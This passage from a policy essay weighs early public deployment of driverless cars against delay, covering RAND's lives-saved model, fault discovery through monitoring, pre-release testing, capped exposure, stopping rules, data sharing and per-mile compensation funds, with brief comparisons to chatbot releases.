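Low trust may slow adoption without stopping it. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2026) cites a survey in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and 61% said they would be afraid to. Koopman and Widen cite another survey, by Liu and colleagues (2018), in which people would tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its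 cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. Waymo gives half a million rides a week, so enough people will ride to support a large service even if most will not.

In the simple version of RAND's model, an early launch would save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance that it led to a freeze from 2022 to 2042 was above roughly 87%. This assumes that nearly perfect cars would spread after the freeze as in the waiting example, saving about 500,000 lives by 2070.

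Waiting 20 years is an extreme alternative, though. In the same model, delaying the whole transition by two years for better testing would cause about 75,000 additional deaths. The delay would be worth it if the testing lowered the chance of a freeze by more than about 13 percentage points. Testing one company's software for a few more weeks would cause far fewer additional deaths, because other cars would stay on the road and people could keep switching to them.

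### Conditions for learning from the public

Public use is easiest to defend as a way of finding faults if the company is likely to notice a harmless event before a fatal one. Suppose a fraction q of events kill somebody, and the company notices every death and a fraction d of the harmless events. The chance that it discovers the fault through a death is

q / (q + (1 − q) × d).

If one event in ten is fatal, the results are:

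| Share of harmless events the company notices | Chance that a death reveals the fault |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| None | 100% |

Fleet size doesn't appear in this formula. A company with a smaller fleet takes longer to find the fault but is just as likely to find it through a death. Limiting the fleet helps mainly after the fault is found, by reducing repeat failures before the fix. Good monitoring therefore has to be in place from the first day. Driverless car companies can meet this condition for violations that engineers know how to search for. A chatbot company often can't, because the harm happens outside the conversation, and it may not learn of every death.

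Before release, the company should test for every hazard that a competent engineer could foresee. For cars, a reasonable minimum would include traffic laws, known failures of other fleets, and failures of remote assistance. OpenAI and Koopman support testing before release, and Kalra and Groves's argument does not rule it out. Kalra and Groves would object if the list grew into a demand for near perfection. A regulator could prevent this by freezing the list for each release and adding new cases only to the list for the next release.

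Limiting exposure is more controversial, because a cap on driverless cars also delays their benefits. It makes more sense to cap only what is new, so that an established fleet could keep running while a new software release, a new city or freeway driving starts with a small number of cars. OpenAI accepts restricting access to models whose risks would otherwise be unacceptable, but a company that fears losing customers to a faster rival has a reason to judge its own model safe enough without restrictions.

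Stopping rules need to be in place before launch, just as drug trials often have an independent board that can end them early. Koopman wants regulators to be able to force a stand-down. In a presentation to San Francisco's transportation authority on the day California suspended Cruise's permits, Koopman (2023) also said there should be no deaths for several years. That was reasonable for the small fleets of 2023, but as an automatic trigger it would be too strict for a fleet as large as Waymo's is now. Even with a death rate 80% below the 2013 human average, such a fleet would have only about a 26% chance of going three years without a fatal crash.

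Koopman also asked for reports of injuries, traffic violations and disruption to emergency crews, and for audits of companies' self-reported data. *Mutual Benefit* gives an ethical reason to go further and share the data. A company that keeps a dangerous road situation secret exposes the public to unnecessary risk from other companies' testing. Companies resist sharing because of competition, lawsuits and bad publicity. A survey cited by the Progressive Policy Institute suggests that openness may not earn them much trust in the short term either, although Waymo publishes more safety data than its competitors.

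Compensation should reach injured people quickly, without their having to prove which line of software was at fault. A company could pay into a fund for every mile its fleet drives. If a fault killed one person per 200 million miles and the fund paid $10 million for each death, the cost would be five cents a mile, which is small next to a taxi fare. Companies may object to paying when they were not negligent, and victims' lawyers would object if the fund replaced the right to sue. The fund could provide a guaranteed first payment and leave courts free to award more.

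Anyone who thinks a company needs people's consent before putting them at risk will reject even this arrangement, because paying them afterwards doesn't mean they agreed. Public authorities can only partly answer that objection by deciding in advance which risks to allow and listening to the people most exposed. In Austin, that would have meant giving the school district a formal say before Waymo's cars started driving past its bus stops.
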